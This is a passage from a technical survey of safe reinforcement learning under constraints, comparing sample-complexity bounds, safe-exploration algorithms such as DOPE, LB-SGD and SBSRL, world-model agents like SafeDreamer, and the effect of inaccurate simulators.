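Suppose that λ = 1 and an action leads with equal probability to state X or state Y. From Y, the agent collects a reward of 0 and a signal of 1. From X, it can collect either a reward of 0 and a signal of 1.1, or a reward of 1 and a signal of 0. Backward planning chooses the first option because it has the higher score. But the second option makes X and Y differ more in both reward and signal, which increases the bonus one step earlier. If the bonus is 0.1σ, the estimated total at that earlier step is 1.055 with the first option and 1.1 with the second.

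The proof assumes that working backwards finds the policy with the highest estimated total in each round. In this example, it doesn't. Cutting totals off at H causes a related difficulty. Efroni and colleagues had already found that they couldn't fit such a cut-off into a linear program.

A bonus that depends only on the number of visits would remove the problem with σ. But it would have to allow for the full range of values at every step instead of their variance, so it would probably need about H times as many episodes. The gap therefore casts more doubt on the power of H than on the improvement in S.

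### Comparing episodes with simulator samples

The simulator bounds are in transitions, while the online bounds are in episodes of H transitions. The simulator bounds also assume that the transition probabilities are the same at every step. The table converts both to transitions, replaces 1/(1−γ) with H, and gives their values for the problem above.

| | Simulator, one table | Online, a table for each step |
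|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | SAH³/ε² (10 million) | SAH⁴/ε² (100 million) |
| Strict | SAH⁵/(ζ²ε²) (250 million) | SAH⁶/(ζ²ε²) (2.5 billion) |

The online learner needs ten times as many transitions, but it also has ten tables to learn. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) shows why learning separate tables multiplies the number of transitions needed by H. In its hard problems, the agent chooses when to leave a starting state, travels through a tree to one of about S states and takes an action there. It then lands in a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step for the rest of the episode, or a bad state, which gives none. One combination of departure time, state and action has a slightly better chance of reaching the good state.

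That combination must raise the chance by about ε/H to be worth ε. Detecting such a difference takes about H²/ε² trials, and there are about SAH combinations to test, so the lower bound is about SAH³/ε² episodes. If the probabilities were the same at every step, the departure time wouldn't matter and the lower bound would be about SAH²/ε² episodes.

A simulator would still help on these problems, because it can test in a single query a combination that the online learner needs a whole episode to test, but it doesn't help in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues point out that when the probabilities differ by step, even a learner with a simulator needs on the order of SAH⁴/ε² transitions. A constrained problem can't be easier than an unconstrained one in the worst case, so the online bound under relaxed feasibility has the best possible order.

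The evidence for strict feasibility is weaker. Liu, Li and Yang compare their bound with the lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues, which counts simulator queries in discounted problems that use the same table at every step. Replacing 1/(1−γ) with H turns that lower bound into SAH⁵/(ζ²ε²) transitions. Because this counts transitions rather than episodes, the two bounds still differ by a factor of H. Using a separate table for each step probably explains the difference, as it does without a constraint, but that would need its own proof.

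A learner that can't jump between states can do as well as one that can, because it needs accurate estimates only for states that some policy reaches easily, and the bonuses eventually lead the agent to those. If even the policy most likely to reach a state gets there only once in a thousand episodes, what happens there can change a policy's expected total by at most 10/1,000 = 0.01, so a crude estimate is enough.

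For problems small enough to list every state, a simulator doesn't seem to reduce the order of the number of samples needed, provided that the gap in the proof can be closed. This result doesn't extend to very large state spaces. Mistakes are still safer in a simulator.

### Memory, planning and the margin

In the example, the model has up to 100 million entries, compared with 300,000 numbers for Triple-Q. The learner also stores the counts it is collecting for the next update. If the environment behaves the same way at every step, all ten tables estimate the same thing. Merging them would save memory and samples, but the table for step 5 would then share its samples with the later ones, and the proof would no longer apply.

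Planning takes the most computing time. For relaxed feasibility, T is of order H⁴/ε⁴, so each episode needs about 10,000 rounds of planning. These take about 17 minutes, as in the simulator algorithm, but here they are repeated every episode, which adds up to more than 300 years over 10 million episodes.

Most of this work is repeated because the loop restarts at λ = 0 in every episode, although the model and the bonuses don't change between updates. The learner can instead keep the same mixture until the next update. In the example there can be at most about 1.1 million updates, which cuts the planning time to about 35 years. With a single constraint, bisection should again replace the 10,000 rounds with about a dozen, cutting the planning time further to around two weeks. Liu, Li and Yang propose neither shortcut, and bisection needs exact planning, so it too depends on closing the gap.

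The constants are large here as well. If the agent spreads 10 million episodes evenly, it tries each action about 1,000 times in each state at each step, and the latest update uses 256 of those tries. With a 5% failure probability, the second term of the bonus alone is about 130, although no total can exceed 10. Every estimate would still be at its cap, and the agent would have learned nothing. A practical version would need much smaller bonuses than the theorem requires.

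For strict feasibility, the learner also needs the value of ζ to set Δ. Vaswani and colleagues first estimate ζ with a simulator. The learner could instead estimate it with an ordinary online method, which should take on the order of SAH³/ζ² episodes, no more than the order of the main bound. MA-OPS, the algorithm in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, doesn't need ζ, but it has to start from a policy already known to be safe.

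## Keeping to the constraint while learning

A learner without a simulator does real damage when it tries an unsafe policy, and a guarantee of zero cumulative violation still allows early breaches. Where breaches are serious, every policy the learner runs has to satisfy V_c(π) ≥ b from the first episode on. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) treats this requirement as the difference between safe exploration and safe reinforcement learning in general. It adds that an agent can't meet the requirement just by stopping right before an unsafe state, since a fast car, for example, needs room to brake.

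### What the learner must know in advance

No learner starting from scratch can guarantee that it will keep to the constraint while learning. In the one-state example with a threshold of 8, a learner that doesn't know which of the two actions is safe must still choose some probability p of playing the first. Its signal is 10p if the first action is safe and 10(1 − p) if the second is. No p makes both at least 8, so any first policy is unsafe in at least one of the two cases.

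The learner therefore needs some prior knowledge. Liu, Li and Yang mention three kinds that earlier work has assumed:

- A safe policy, usually together with its constraint value. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a cautious rule-based controller for a self-driving car.
- A safe action in every state, which suits constraints on single steps.
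- Smoothness, so that one measurement says something about nearby states. If a robot tips over on a slope of 30°, stands on one of 10°, and knows that the slope changes by at most 1° per metre, it can safely drive 20 metres in any direction.

With the first kind, the learner must know a safe policy, because the existence of one isn't enough. This baseline policy, π₀, has margin ζ₀ = V_c(π₀) − b, which can't exceed ζ, the margin of the safest policy.

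### Optimism about reward, pessimism about safety

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, use a baseline policy to explore episodes of H steps safely. DOPE stands for Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration. Written for a signal that must reach b, it works as follows:

1. Build the empirical model from all transitions so far, with a separate table for each step, and put a confidence interval around every probability. For each state-action pair, let u be the sum of the intervals' half-widths over all next states.
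2. Lower the pair's constraint signal by Hu.
3. Raise its reward by H²u/ζ₀.
4. For the first K₀ episodes, run π₀. After that, search for the policy and the model within the intervals that together give the highest adjusted reward while the adjusted signal still reaches b. Run that policy for one episode.

The optimism is double because the learner both adds a reward bonus and picks a favourable model. (DOPE also allows for unknown rewards and signals, with further corrections of the same kind.)

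A favourable model could make an unsafe policy look safe, and step 2 guards against this. The true probabilities and the chosen ones lie in the same intervals, so for any pair they differ by at most 2u in total. Any probability that some next states gain is lost by others, so at most u of it moves. Moving it changes the expected remaining signal by at most Hu, the amount the learner has already subtracted. So, with high probability, every policy that passes the test is safe in the real environment.

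At first, the intervals are so wide that no policy passes, not even π₀. It passes once the total reduction along its route falls below about ζ₀. Bura and colleagues show that over the first K₀ episodes the reductions add up to at most order SH²√(AK₀). If every one of them still exceeded ζ₀, they would add up to more than ζ₀K₀. The opening phase therefore ends after on the order of

S²AH⁴ / ζ₀²

episodes. For 1,000 states, 10 actions, 10 steps and ζ₀ = 2, that is 25 billion. A deterministic baseline tries only one action per state, so for such a policy the same argument should work without the factor A, which leaves 2.5 billion.

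OptPess-LP, by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, replaces the fixed opening phase with a test before each episode. If the pessimistic estimate of π₀'s signal clears the threshold by more than half of ζ₀, the learner plans using only the empirical model. Otherwise, it runs π₀. OptPess-LP's corrections grow with S, while DOPE's grow mainly with √S because DOPE uses narrower intervals for rare next states.

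### What the baseline's margin is worth

DOPE's regret is of order

SH³ √(AK) / ζ₀,

with no violation in any episode, with high probability. OptPess-LP's regret is larger by a factor of √S.

The margin appears because pessimism usually rules out the best policy, which often meets the threshold exactly. The proofs therefore compare the learner with a mixture of the best policy and π₀ that still meets the threshold after the pessimistic correction. Suppose that, after the correction, the best policy appears to miss the threshold by 1 and π₀ appears to clear it by 2. The mixture must then use π₀ a third of the time, which can reduce the reward by up to 3.3 of the 10 units. When the apparent shortfall has shrunk to 0.1, π₀'s share drops to 5%. But if π₀ cleared the threshold by only 0.2, its share would still be a third, even with the smaller shortfall. The reward bonus in step 3 offsets this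 loss, so it must also grow as ζ₀ shrinks.

A learner can't avoid all of this regret. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) constructs two problems, each with one state and two actions. If a learner's violation grows more slowly than √K on the first, its regret on the second must be at least of order √K. The lower bound of order √T/ζ for learners that stay safe in every episode shows that the dependence on a margin is also unavoidable, but the margin in that bound is ζ, not ζ₀. A learner whose baseline has a tiny ζ₀ could perhaps first explore safely to find a policy with a larger margin, then use that policy as its baseline.

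Setting DOPE's average regret equal to ε gives S²AH⁶/(ζ₀²ε²) episodes, or 2.5 trillion for the problem above with ε = 1. A similar formula gives 250 million episodes under strict feasibility for the algorithm of Liu, Li and Yang, which may run unsafe policies while it learns. Safety probably accounts for little of this difference because, as Liu, Li and Yang point out, DOPE's bound comes from an older, looser kind of proof. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) removes a factor of √H from DOPE's regret bound, which reduces the 2.5 trillion episodes to 250 billion.

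Bura and colleagues tested DOPE on a model of media streaming. A device plays packets from a buffer that holds up to 20, and the learner chooses between a fast and a slow service at each of 10 steps. Its goal is to keep the buffer from running empty while using the fast service at most five times on average. The baseline policy used it once. Over 20 runs, neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP violated the constraint, while an optimistic learner without pessimism violated it heavily. DOPE's regret began to level off, but OptPess-LP had explored so little that its regret was still growing linearly. More cautious baselines increased DOPE's regret only moderately.

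These guarantees still apply only to expected totals. Bura and colleagues warn that a system controlled by their algorithm could spend a small fraction of its time in harmful states. This might be unacceptable in a power grid, where entering such a state would trip the breakers.

### A barrier at the limit

Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, use neither a model nor a simulator. They adapt LB-SGD, an optimisation method by Usmanova and co-authors, to discounted CMDPs. The policy has adjustable parameters, and the learner changes them to increase

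V_r(π) + η log( V_c(π) − b ),

where η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the margin V_c − b approaches zero, so it acts as a barrier. In the one-state example, a policy with margin x earns a reward of 2 − x. The expression is then 2 − x + η log x, which is largest at x = η. With η = 0.5, the learner settles on playing safe 85% of the time, for a reward of 1.5 instead of 2. A smaller η brings it closer to the best policy, but also closer to the limit.

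Each update has three steps:

1. Run the current policy n times from the usual starting states. From these runs, estimate its reward and signal, and the gradient of each, which describes how it changes with the parameters.
2. Combine the estimates into the gradient of the whole expression, ∇V_r + η ∇V_c/(V_c − b).
3. Move the parameters in that direction, by a distance of at most α/(√(Mα) + 2β).

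Here α is a cautious estimate of the current margin, β is an upper bound on how fast the signal changes in the chosen direction, and M limits how quickly that rate can change. A step of this length uses at most half of α. If β = 2 and the curvature is negligible, the longest step is 0.1 at a margin of 0.4 and 0.01 at a margin of 0.04. Steps therefore shrink as the policy nears the limit, while the push away from the limit grows. In the one-state example with η = 0.5, this push is ten times as strong as the pull towards higher reward at a margin of 0.05. These two effects keep the margin above a fixed fraction of η throughout learning, with high probability.

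Learning takes more runs near the limit because the gradient is calculated by dividing by the margin, so a given error in the margin distorts the result much more when the margin is small. The number of runs needed grows as the inverse fourth power of the margin, so halving the margin takes 16 times as many runs.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The learner starts from a policy that it knows to be safe by some margin.
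- Near the limit, some change to the parameters always raises the signal at a rate of at least ℓ. Without this, the policy can come exponentially close to the limit, and the number of samples explodes.
- A weaker form of C-NPG-PDA's eigenvalue assumption holds: the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the policy's Fisher information matrix stays above a constant μ.
- As with C-NPG-PDA, the parameters can represent good policies.

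Ni and Kamgarpour prove that the usual tabular softmax policies, which turn a table of scores into probabilities, violate the third assumption as they approach deterministic behaviour. Yet with one constraint, some optimal policy is deterministic in all but at most one state. To satisfy the assumption, the learner has to keep its scores within bounds, so it can only come near such a policy.

With m constraints, the number of samples is of order

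1 / ( μ (1−γ)¹⁰ ε⁶ (ℓ(1−γ)²)^(6m) ),

up to logarithms, for a reward loss of about ε/μ. With one constraint, γ = 0.9, and ε, ℓ and μ all equal to 1, that is 10²². The result depends heavily on ℓ, which could in principle be as large as order 1/(1−γ)², and the formula would then give 10¹⁰. In the one-state example with a softmax policy, ℓ is only about 1.3.

Ni and Kamgarpour's sample bound for LB-SGD is larger by a factor of 1/ε² than the bound for C-NPG-PDA, which guarantees zero violation only on average over rounds. They attribute the difference to safe exploration but leave open whether the safety requirement itself or their analysis is responsible. On a grid world, two competing methods also stayed safe, but only with hand-tuned step sizes. LB-SGD set its own step sizes and found a good policy with fewer samples than the primal-dual competitor.

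*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies the barrier to learning from human feedback. The learner tries slightly altered versions of its policy, so those must be safe too. The proof guarantees that they keep at least half of the policy's minimum safety margin.

### Comparing the two methods

The table compares DOPE with LB-SGD using a tabular softmax policy, again with 1,000 states, 10 actions, a horizon of 10, a permitted loss of 1 and a baseline margin of 2. The memory and work figures for LB-SGD follow from its update rule.

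| | DOPE | LB-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Samples, without constants | 2.5 × 10¹² episodes | about 10⁵⁰ |
| Increase when the permitted loss halves | 4 times | at least 64 times |
| Numbers stored | up to 100 million | about 30,000 |
| Work per episode | a linear program with 100 million unknowns | a few hundred operations |

The sample count for LB-SGD is so much larger than 10²² because a tabular softmax policy of this size that visits every state has a μ of at most 1/10,000. A permitted loss of 1 then requires ε = 1/10,000 in the formula. Policies with few parameters can have a larger μ, and the method suits them better. Neither sample count is a good guide to practice, but under the theorems the model-based learner is clearly better on samples and the model-free one on memory and time per episode.

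DOPE as written takes an impractical amount of computing time because it solves a huge linear program in each of trillions of episodes. Solving a new program only when a visit count has doubled would probably reduce the number of programs to a few million. OptPess-LP's programs have only 100,000 unknowns. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* avoids linear programs in linear CMDPs. Its learner finds the weight on safety by bisection, and the computing time doesn't depend on the number of states. The learner runs the baseline only while its estimates for the baseline itself are still uncertain, and the number of such episodes grows only with the logarithm of K.

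LB-SGD's guarantee covers its last policy, while DOPE's regret bound covers the average over all its policies. Each of DOPE's policies is safe, so one picked at random is safe too.

### How many samples safety adds

Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, study how many extra samples safety requires when the learner explores first and only then receives a reward function, for which it computes a good policy. Their method, SWEET, keeps a set of policies that are safe even under pessimistic estimates, and always runs the one whose outcome the model predicts with the least certainty. The set contains only the baseline policy while the model is still poor.

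A safe learner can study what unsafe policies do by mixing them with the baseline. In the one-state example, a policy that plays the risky action 20% of the time just meets the safety constraint. It gathers the same information about that action as a policy that always plays it, but takes five times as long.

On a scale where an episode's total runs from 0 to 1, SWEET needs on the order of

(HS²A/Δ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²)

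episodes, where Δ is the safest policy's margin and κ the baseline's. The best comparable method without a constraint needs HS²A/ε². The baseline's margin affects only a term that doesn't grow as ε shrinks. "Nearly no additional" samples is therefore right if Δ is a sizeable fraction of the range. With Δ = 0.2, which corresponds to a margin of 2 in 10 steps, safe exploration takes 25 times as many. If the final policy must also meet a constraint exactly, its margin enters the bound in the same way.

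### Starting with less knowledge

The baseline's margin is easy to estimate. Li and colleagues have the learner run the baseline until the measured margin is at least three times a bound on the statistical error. With H = 10, a margin of 2, ten million planned episodes and a 5% failure probability, this takes roughly 2,300 episodes, all of them safe.

However, their definition of a safe episode is loose. At the start of each episode, the learner tosses a weighted coin to choose between the baseline and a more exploratory policy. The constraint only has to hold on average over the toss, so the exploratory policy may be unsafe when the learner runs it.

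The problem is harder when the learner doesn't start with a safe policy. Liu, Zhou and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, needs to know only that some policy satisfies the constraint with a certain margin. It tightens the constraint strongly at first and relaxes it over time, so the cumulative violation stays below a constant however long learning lasts. For 1,000 states, 10 actions, 10 steps and a margin of 2, that constant is of order 10¹⁴, which is the most violation that could accumulate over 10 trillion episodes with no signal. Li and colleagues also keep the violation below a constant when neither a safe policy nor its margin is known, by using an initial phase to find a safe policy.

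Other recent work limits violations without ruling them out. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that, for any fixed amount, the share of episodes that miss the threshold by more than that amount shrinks to zero. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) keeps hard violation nearly constant by using safety margins that shrink over time, though larger margins lower the reward more. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) limits violations of constraints on single steps. It assumes only that a safe policy exists from the starting state, whereas earlier methods needed known safe actions or a safe action in every state.

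The E4 algorithm (Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape) replaces the baseline with worst-case planning. It treats a state as known once it has tried every action there often enough. In unknown states it tries the least-used action, but as soon as the cost budget is at risk, it switches to an escape policy that returns to known states. It computes this policy for the worst transition probabilities that its data and prior knowledge allow. With high probability, E4 keeps the expected discounted cost within the limit throughout and finds a near-optimal safe policy, using samples and computing time polynomial in S, the horizon and 1/ε.

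That guarantee also requires prior knowledge. If the agent knows nothing about a new state, then in the worst case no action leads back, and no escape policy is guaranteed to stay within the budget.

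## Neural-network agents, learned world models and imperfect simulators

Agents for problems too large for a table, such as controlling a walking robot from camera images, usually store their policies and value estimates in neural networks. The theorems about tables don't cover these agents, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. In most of these experiments, the constraint limits a cost.

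### What engineering simulators provide

A physics simulator computes a robot's next state from its current state and the forces acting on it. In principle, a program can query it from any state by setting the positions and speeds. Most safe agents only restart the simulator and run their policy from the usual starting states, in many copies at once. In terms of the theory, they have online access to many copies of the environment.

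Three model-free methods are common in this setting. TRPO-Lagrangian is a primal-dual loop that changes the policy network by a small, bounded step in each round. CPO (constrained policy optimisation) bounds its steps in the same way, but it chooses the step that raises the reward most while keeping the estimated cost within the limit, without a running multiplier. CRPO switches between improving the reward and reducing the cost. All three need an up-to-date estimate of the policy's total cost per episode.

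How easily an agent can get an up-to-date episode cost depends on how the copies of the simulator share the work. *SB-TRPO* (2025) follows the usual pattern on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of navigation and movement tasks. It runs 20 copies for 1,000 steps each per round, and 20 million steps in total. Modern graphics processors can run thousands of copies, so they can produce the same 20,000 steps per round by running 2,000 copies for ten steps each. This is faster, but if episodes last 1,000 steps and all the copies start together, episodes end only once every 100 rounds. Between those rounds, the agent has to rely on an outdated cost.

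*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) solves this by staggering the copies. It divides 2,000 copies into 100 groups of 20 and starts the groups ten steps apart, so that every round covers all parts of the episode. Adding up the groups' average costs gives an estimate of the cost of a whole episode. In the test task, a simple robot must reach a series of goals and spend at most 25 steps per episode in hazardous areas. With CPO, the average cost was 55 when all 2,000 copies started together and 27 when they were staggered.

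That is still over the limit, so Lim and Yoo also tighten the constraint by a margin for statistical error. The table gives their results for CPO, averaged over eight training runs of 500 rounds.

| Copies | Total steps | Reward without margin | Cost without margin | Reward with margin | Cost with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 million | 14.6 | 27.1 | 7.6 | 13.9 |
| 4,000 | 20 million | 17.3 | 26.3 | 13.4 | 20.0 |
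| 8,000 | 40 million | 21.2 | 27.0 | 18.8 | 21.2 |
| 16,000 | 80 million | 23.1 | 25.7 | 22.3 | 22.7 |
| 32,000 | 160 million | 23.8 | 25.1 | 23.4 | 23.1 |

The margin reduces the reward by about half with 2,000 copies but by almost nothing with 32,000, because it shrinks as copies are added. If the robot spends each ten-step stretch either entirely inside a hazard or entirely outside, the formula gives a margin of roughly 11 with 2,000 copies and 2.6 with 32,000. These values are close to the gaps between the limit and the measured costs. The tabular algorithms tighten the constraint in the same way, but their margin comes from a worst-case proof, whereas this one is computed from the data.

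A second part of the margin is meant to correct for starting each ten-step stretch in a state that earlier policies reached. It made little difference here, and Lim and Yoo suggest testing it on tasks where policies change the starting states more.

Increasing the number of copies from 2,000 to 8,000 multiplied the training time by 3.2 for the simple robot and by 3.9 for a car-like one, so for the car the hardware was already almost fully busy at 2,000. For the same number of steps, a few copies that run whole episodes generally earn more reward than thousands that run short stretches. But with 8,000 copies, the agents reached rewards comparable to the usual setup and satisfied the constraints better, in substantially less time.

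### Agents that learn a world model

A world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen next. It plays the part of the empirical model in problems too large for a table. SafeDreamer, by Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, compresses each camera image into a short code and learns to predict the next code, the reward and the cost from the current code and action. The agent can use these predictions in two ways:

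- Online planning: before every decision, it samples 500 action sequences of 15 steps, predicts their outcomes, and keeps the best ones that appear safe. It repeats this six times, which takes about 45,000 predictions per decision.
- Background planning: it trains a policy network on imagined runs of 15 steps, with a multiplier on the cost. Acting then takes only one pass through the network.

On five Safety Gymnasium tasks with camera input, the background version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model agent, with 94.3% less cost after 2 million steps. On a simulated racetrack, its average cost was 0.43 and its reward was 25.3, compared with 56.4 and 32.2 for the same kind of agent without a constraint. In a simpler car-racing game, where the cost is the number of skids, the constraint reduced the cost from 580 to 0.04 and the reward only from 775 to 763.

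The safety of such an agent depends on how well its model predicts danger. When Huang, Ji and colleagues stopped training the model to reconstruct its images, the cost did not fall. They also had to set the cost limit to 2 instead of 0 for the camera tasks, because the model might predict a tiny cost even in a completely safe state, and the planner would then reject every action.

A perfect model isn't enough to keep an agent safe. One baseline in the SafeDreamer paper planned 15 steps ahead in the true simulator, with no estimate of what would happen afterwards, and struggled to stay safe in a task with moving obstacles. In addition to its world model, SafeDreamer learns a value network that estimates the cost beyond the planning horizon.

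A simulator can help to train a world model by providing information that the finished agent won't have. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) learns two world models, one from camera images and one from the simulator's full state. During training, it uses the full-state model to improve the image model and to estimate how good or dangerous a situation is. The deployed agent uses only the images. *SafeDojo* (2026) extends the approach to robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, training them inside a learned model that predicts video.

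### Steps, hours and memory

World-model agents need fewer environment steps but more computation per step, because they also train the model and generate imagined runs. PIGDreamer's second world model adds to this computation. Huang, Wang and colleagues report a 136% improvement in performance with a 28% increase in training time.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports training times for model-free agents on a single RTX 4090 graphics card. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, ran for 200 million steps in under an hour on tasks with sensor readings. DrQ, a method for images, took about half an hour to train for 1 million steps on swinging up and balancing a pole. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 3.2 hours for PPO with a multiplier on a task with a four-legged robot, also on an RTX 4090.

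These times depend too much on the task, the input and the simulator to show how much slower a world-model agent would be. SafeDreamer also trained on a different card, an RTX 3090 Ti, and its task of steering around obstacles is much harder than balancing a pole.

The rewards and costs are also hard to compare. Lim and Yoo rebuilt the goal task in their own simulator and allowed a cost of 25, while SafeDreamer's limit was 2 with camera input and 0 with sensor readings. Huang, Ji and colleagues ran both SafeDreamer and model-free agents on two tasks with sensor readings. They gave the model-free agents larger networks than usual and a slightly looser limit, 2 instead of 0. SafeDreamer earned more reward at lower cost for the same number of steps. The model-free agents reduced their costs but struggled to earn much reward. This supports the claim that a world model saves samples, at least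 with a strict limit, but the comparison leaves out training time, which is probably shorter for model-free agents. None of these papers reports steps, hours and memory for both kinds of agent trained on the same task and hardware.

Memory use has to be estimated from the agents' designs. Lim and Yoo's networks have two hidden layers of 64 units, so the policy and the two value networks hold about 24,000 numbers for the simple robot. The current batch is much larger. With 8,000 copies, it holds 80,000 observations of 60 numbers each, or 4.8 million numbers, which the agent discards after every round. A world-model agent keeps its past experience to train the model. A 64×64 colour image takes about 12 kilobytes, so a million of them take about 12 gigabytes uncompressed. As with tables, the model-free agent needs much less memory, but with images most of the difference comes from the stored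 data rather than the model.

Which saving matters more depends on whether the agent takes its steps on a real system or in a simulator. At 20 decisions per second, 2 million steps on a real robot take 28 hours and 40 million take 23 days. In a fast simulator, both may take less than an hour. A learned model is therefore most useful when the agent has to learn on the real system.

### Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning

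SafeDreamer does not estimate the error in its world model or guarantee safety during learning. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) aims to do both. In tabular problems, DOPE explores safely by lowering the constraint signal wherever its model is uncertain. The paper's method, SBSRL, instead keeps a finite set of possible environments and requires the policy to be safe in all of them.

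The next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus random noise. The learner describes its uncertainty about this function with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A kernel determines how similar a function's values are at nearby points. After each observation, the process gives a best estimate and a confidence band around it. With L as the limit on an episode's expected cost, the algorithm is as follows:

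1. Draw M random functions from the process before learning starts. Each is a possible version of the environment.
2. At the start of each episode, clip all M functions to the current confidence band.
3. Find the policy with the highest reward under the best estimate, subject to two conditions. Its expected cost must be at most L − Δ in every one of the M environments, and it must pass through states and actions whose total uncertainty reaches a set minimum.
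4. Run the policy for one episode, add the data, and return to step 2.
5. When no policy meets both conditions, drop the second and return the best remaining policy.

The minimum on uncertainty makes the learner explore only when the most rewarding policy would give it too little information. Earlier methods usually add an exploration bonus to the reward, and the size of that bonus needs careful tuning.

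The guarantee works because, if M is large enough, at least one of the M functions is probably close to the true one. Suppose it differs from the truth by at most ν in each of the k coordinates of the state. In an episode of H steps, the policy's true cost can then differ from its cost in that environment by at most

Δ = ν √k H² C / σ,

where C is the largest possible cost per step and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. One factor of H appears because an error can occur at every step, and the other because each error can affect all the remaining steps. The learner doesn't know which function is the close one, so it applies the tightened limit to all of them. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy it runs is then safe, including the final one.

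This holds under three assumptions:

- The noise is Gaussian, with the same known σ everywhere.
- The true function differs from the learner's initial estimate by a function whose norm is at most a known bound B. The norm measures how large and how irregular the difference is.
- Some policy is safe by a margin of at least Δ in every environment that this prior knowledge allows.

The third assumption takes the place of the baseline policy in tabular safe exploration. With further smoothness conditions, Vignola and colleagues prove that learning ends after finitely many episodes. The final policy is within ε of the best policy that can be reached from the starting ones along a continuous path of policies that all satisfy the constraint with the same safety margin. For example, a car may be able to pass an obstacle on either side, with a starting policy that passes on the left. If the policies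 in between would hit the obstacle, the guarantee doesn't cover the policies that pass on the right, even if they are better.

### How many samples are enough

The proof requires roughly

M = log(1/δ) × exp( k (B²/2 + φ(ν)) ),

where exp(−φ(ν)) is the probability that a random function from the process, measured from the initial estimate, stays within ν of zero everywhere. This number grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. If the expression in the inner brackets is 3 and δ is 5%, the learner needs about 1,200 functions for two coordinates, 490,000 for four and 4 billion for seven.

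A realistic ν would require even more functions. With H = 100, k = 4, C = 1 and σ = 0.1, keeping Δ to 1 requires a ν of 0.000005, and a random function is very rarely that close to the truth everywhere. A larger ν requires fewer functions, but Δ then takes up more of the limit.

Computing time grows in proportion to M because the planner simulates every candidate policy in every environment, though these simulations can run in parallel. With M = 30, each experiment took less than an hour and a half on one RTX 4090, but Vignola and colleagues don't report how the time changes with M. By their formula, 30 functions are enough at δ = 5% only if the bound gives each random function at least a 9.5% chance of being close to the truth. They describe the formula as a conservative worst case and found that far fewer functions were enough in practice.

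The main experiments used two standard tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a moving cart. Over five runs, SBSRL satisfied the safety constraint in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that enforced the constraint only under the best estimate violated it on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than ActSafe, an earlier method that explores for a fixed number of episodes before optimizing for reward.

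These experiments support the idea more than they support the theorem. The theorem doesn't cover the main runs, which drew a fresh random prediction at every step instead of keeping M fixed functions. A separate comparison tested the fixed functions and found no violations on either task. Redrawing the functions after every episode led to a small violation with the cart, at most 0.03 on average. The planner also penalized constraint violations instead of enforcing the constraints exactly.

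Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate, because their computing time grows with the cube of the number of observations. For larger problems, Vignola and colleagues replaced the random functions with five neural networks and gave up the guarantee. They tested this version on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a pile of tyres, making 60 decisions per second. The networks first learned from 25,000 transitions, or about seven minutes, of safe but mediocre driving. The agent then practised on the real car for 75 episodes. In three repetitions, it kept the energy lost in collisions within the limit and improved on its starting policy. A version that averaged the five networks' estimates of this energy lost more of it during training. In a simulated cart task, using more than five networks increased the safety margin and slightly reduced the reward.

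### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator can replace such practice on the real system, but only if it is accurate. The sample bounds for simulators all assume that the simulator draws next states from the true transition probabilities. If it doesn't, more queries only bring the learner closer to the best policy for the simulator rather than for the real system.

Suppose that, for every state and action, the total-variation distance between the simulated and the real transition probabilities is at most d. This distance is the share of probability that would have to move from some next states to others to make the two match. Let e be the largest error in a policy's constraint value, from any starting state. After one step, the error has two sources:

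- The simulator may lead to the wrong next state. At most a share d of the probability is in the wrong place, and the values of two states differ by at most 1/(1−γ), so this adds at most d/(1−γ).
- Even from the right next state, the simulated value may be off by up to e.

Both effects begin one step later, so the discount factor applies to them:

e ≤ γ d/(1−γ) + γe, and therefore e ≤ γd/(1−γ)².

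With γ = 0.9 and d = 0.01, the error can be up to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 10. This bound is close to the true worst case. For example, suppose a machine gives a signal of 1 at every step it runs. If it never breaks in the simulator but has a 1% chance of breaking at each real step, its simulated value is 10 and its real value is about 9.17. At γ = 0.99, the same d gives an error of up to 99 on a scale from 0 to 100, so the bound rules out almost no errors. The machine's simulated value would then be 100 and its real value about 50.

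Constraint tightening can compensate for this error if the safest policy exceeds the threshold by a large enough margin. With a threshold of 8, the learner would plan for 8.9 in the simulator. If the safest policy reaches 10 there, this is possible, though it reduces the reward somewhat. If the safest policy reaches only 8.5, no policy qualifies. The margin in the simulator must therefore be at least 0.9. If only the real margin ζ is known, it must be at least 1.8 to guarantee this, because the simulator may underestimate the safest policy by 0.9.

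A better simulator can reduce the error, but confirming the improvement takes real data. Even with only two possible next states, estimating a probability near one half with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 2,500 real trials, and the learner would need that many for each relevant pair of state and action.

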